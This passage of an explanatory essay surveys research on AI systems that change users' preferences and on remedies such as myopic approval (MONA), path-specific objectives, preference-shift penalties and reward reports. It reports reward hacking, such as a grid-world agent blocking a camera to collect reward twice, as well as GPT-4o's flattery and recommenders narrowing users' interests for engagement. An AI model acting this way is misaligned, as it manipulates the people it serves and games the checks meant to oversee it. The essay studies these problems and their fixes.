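In the third task, an agent in a small grid world had to push one block into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected the block going in. By blocking the camera with one block, the agent could push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the one-step agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range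 of horizons.

The effect of approval depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish each application and based the approval on the resulting decision. The hidden message returned, because a tone that revealed nationality led the frozen model to better-scoring decisions. Similarly, approving a recommender's choices based on the clicks that followed would bring back much of the original incentive.

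The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder but which later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have found it. In January 2025, they didn't recommend the method for existing systems, whose mistakes they considered detectable and limited.

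MONA also can't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. GPT-4o's flattery earned approval immediately, so a one-step horizon would not have removed the incentive to flatter. An agent can also earn approval by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Taking the user's changes out of the reward

A recommender may have good reasons to plan ahead, such as earning a user's loyalty with reliable suggestions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long planning horizon and removes only the reward that comes from changing the user.

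The designer first marks part of the environment as delicate, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify the right ones. The agent's score for an action is then the reward the action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. In symbols, if $Z$ is the delicate part, $a$ the action and $\bar a$ the default, training increases

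$$U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

instead of the usual $U(a,\ Z_a)$.

In the two-state example, suppose the default is balanced content, which leaves the user's interests varied. Each step is then scored as if the user's interests were still varied, whatever the recommender has shown. Provocative content scores 0.4 at every step and balanced content scores 0.5, so balanced content is best at any discount factor.

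This differs from rewarding an agent for keeping people as they are, because the agent still responds to changes in the delicate part but earns nothing by causing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with an agent sent to fetch ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1 and a short one brings 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person hadn't moved. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

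They also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as something the recommender could fairly try to increase. Over 100 random seeds, interests changed less with this objective than with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping, the original study's remedy, slowed the change at first but eventually led to more of it.

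Users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Removing an incentive protects people only if side effects are unlikely to harm them. A path-specific objective does not stop a recommender from narrowing users' interests as a by-product of seeking immediate clicks.

The score is also hard to calculate outside a simulator, because nobody can observe how the same user would respond both with and without a change in their interests. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that for effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity, so the designer needs further assumptions about how people change.

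### Rewarding what the user originally liked

One such assumption is that people's preferences would have stayed the same. The company models what a user likes at the start, freezes the model and rewards the recommender for the engagement the model predicts. Actual clicks no longer affect the reward, so narrowing the user's interests does not increase it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat this as a special case of their method. In the news simulation, holding interests at their starting values worked almost as well as predicting how they would have changed.

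But real people's interests change over months and years, and Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a frozen model becomes outdated. If a user develops an interest in politics on their own, the system will keep showing them little political content, however often they click on it. The company could update the model from recent clicks, but those clicks also reflect any changes the recommender has caused. If the updated model includes interests that the recommender narrowed, the recommender will again be rewarded for narrowing them.

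The company therefore has to separate the changes its recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this an open problem. They also explain why some remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function, don't solve it. Those remedies assume that the system's next observations don't depend on the hidden thing it might tamper with, but a recommender mostly observes clicks, which depend directly on the user's interests.

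### Penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues try to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. For comparison, they simulate the same users with random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

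The new recommender then trains on a reward with three parts:

$$r(u_t)+\nu_1\, r(u_0)+\nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

The three parts measure how engaging the chosen item is under the user's current preferences $u_t$, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ they would have had with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two parts matter. A recommender can still change its users' preferences, but it loses reward if the items it shows would have had little appeal without that change.

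Whether this is enough depends on the weights. In the two-state example, assume that random recommendations would have left the user's interests varied. With both weights at 1, balanced content earns $3\times 0.5$, or 1.5, and provocative content shown to a narrowed user earns $0.8+0.4+0.4$, or 1.6. Narrowing still increases the return, but only at a discount factor above about 0.97, compared with 0.77 without the penalty. With both weights at 2, balanced content earns 2.5 and provocative content earns 2.4, so narrowing increases the return at no discount factor.

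Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Users with certain preferences were more predictable, and so more profitable. The table shows total engagement, averaged over 1,000 runs, when the recommenders could train directly on these users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
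| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from content that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. The penalised systems were trained on the quantities in the last two columns, so their higher scores there show that the training worked, but not that users were better off.

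A company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. Training on that model gave similar results, with engagement of 5.48 with the penalty and 6.40 without it. But the model estimated the sum of the three measures for the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so it could help a company choose between them, but it could badly mislead a company checking whether one recommender was safe enough. Real users' preferences also depend on friends, news and much else that the simulation left out.

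### Which preferences should count

The penalty is based partly on the user's initial preferences and partly on preferences the user never actually had, and neither is obviously the right standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* directly addresses the question of which preferences to use by assigning a person a different reward function for each state of mind.

In its main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want them, and his original self rates each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose the system has three steps and doing nothing counts as 0. Whether it should show Bob conspiracy theories throughout depends on which Bob does the rating:

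| Whose rating counts | Total for three showings | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | Show them |
| Bob as he was at the start | 3 × −100 = −300 | Do nothing |

A recommender trained on total clicks roughly follows the first rule, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. A chatbot trained on ratings that people give after reading its answers is closer to the second, because an answer can influence the person before they rate it. Developers therefore choose between a person's earlier and later preferences, even if they never discuss the choice.

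Most people would want the original Bob to decide, but this rule fails if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first models him. The system will then keep him that way and draw him back in if he loses interest. Updating the model regularly may not help, because a Bob who believes in conspiracies will keep asking for more.

Rewarding an AI assistant for satisfying a person's original preferences can even encourage it to change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates each step at −10.

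As with the jazz listener, we can't tell from the numbers alone which of Bob's selves should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a different story in which the influence on Bob looks desirable.

They also propose a rule that avoids choosing between the selves. The system may influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for any version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out playing jazz to a listener who dislikes it at first. The rule would suit a tutor whose pupil wants the lessons beforehand and is glad of them afterward. When a person's earlier and later selves disagree strongly, the rule often prevents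 the system from acting at all.

These examples are tiny and assume that the designer knows every version of the person in advance. They prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their optimism seems reasonable for a friend who knows Bob well and can talk to him, but a recommender with millions of users needs a written rule.

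### Recording what a system optimises

If no objective is right for every system, outsiders need to know which one a company has chosen. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a reward report, which explains what a system optimises, and update it as the system changes. The report records which kinds of feedback the system uses, which performance measures the designers considered and why they chose its states, actions and rewards. It also states when the developers must revise it. Existing documentation, such as model cards, mainly describes a finished model or data set, so it can soon become outdated if a system keeps learning or its maker regularly retrains it.

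*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a six-section form. One section, on optimisation intent, covers performance measures and ways the system might fail. Another covers the outside organisations and people the system will interact with, and how it will remain accountable to them.

A useful report on the two-state recommender would give the discount factor, explain why the company raised it from 0 to 0.9, and mention any change in the training method, such as adding population-based training. The company would also have to monitor how users' interests change, because a change in what advertisers pay can alter the recommender's behaviour even if the software stays the same.

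Gilbert and colleagues want outside bodies to use these reports to oversee systems in safety-critical fields. Regulators could inspect the reports, and people harmed by a system could cite them in court. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update contains some of what such a report would record, but OpenAI published it after the update had reached users.

A report is a small burden compared with a 30% loss of engagement, but it doesn't change the reward. A company could accurately report that it maximises viewing time over three months and carry on doing so. Its designers also can't report an incentive they haven't noticed. And a company has a reason to describe its aims vaguely if competitors can read the report or a court can use it against the company, so the report's usefulness would depend largely on whether an outsider could check it against the system.
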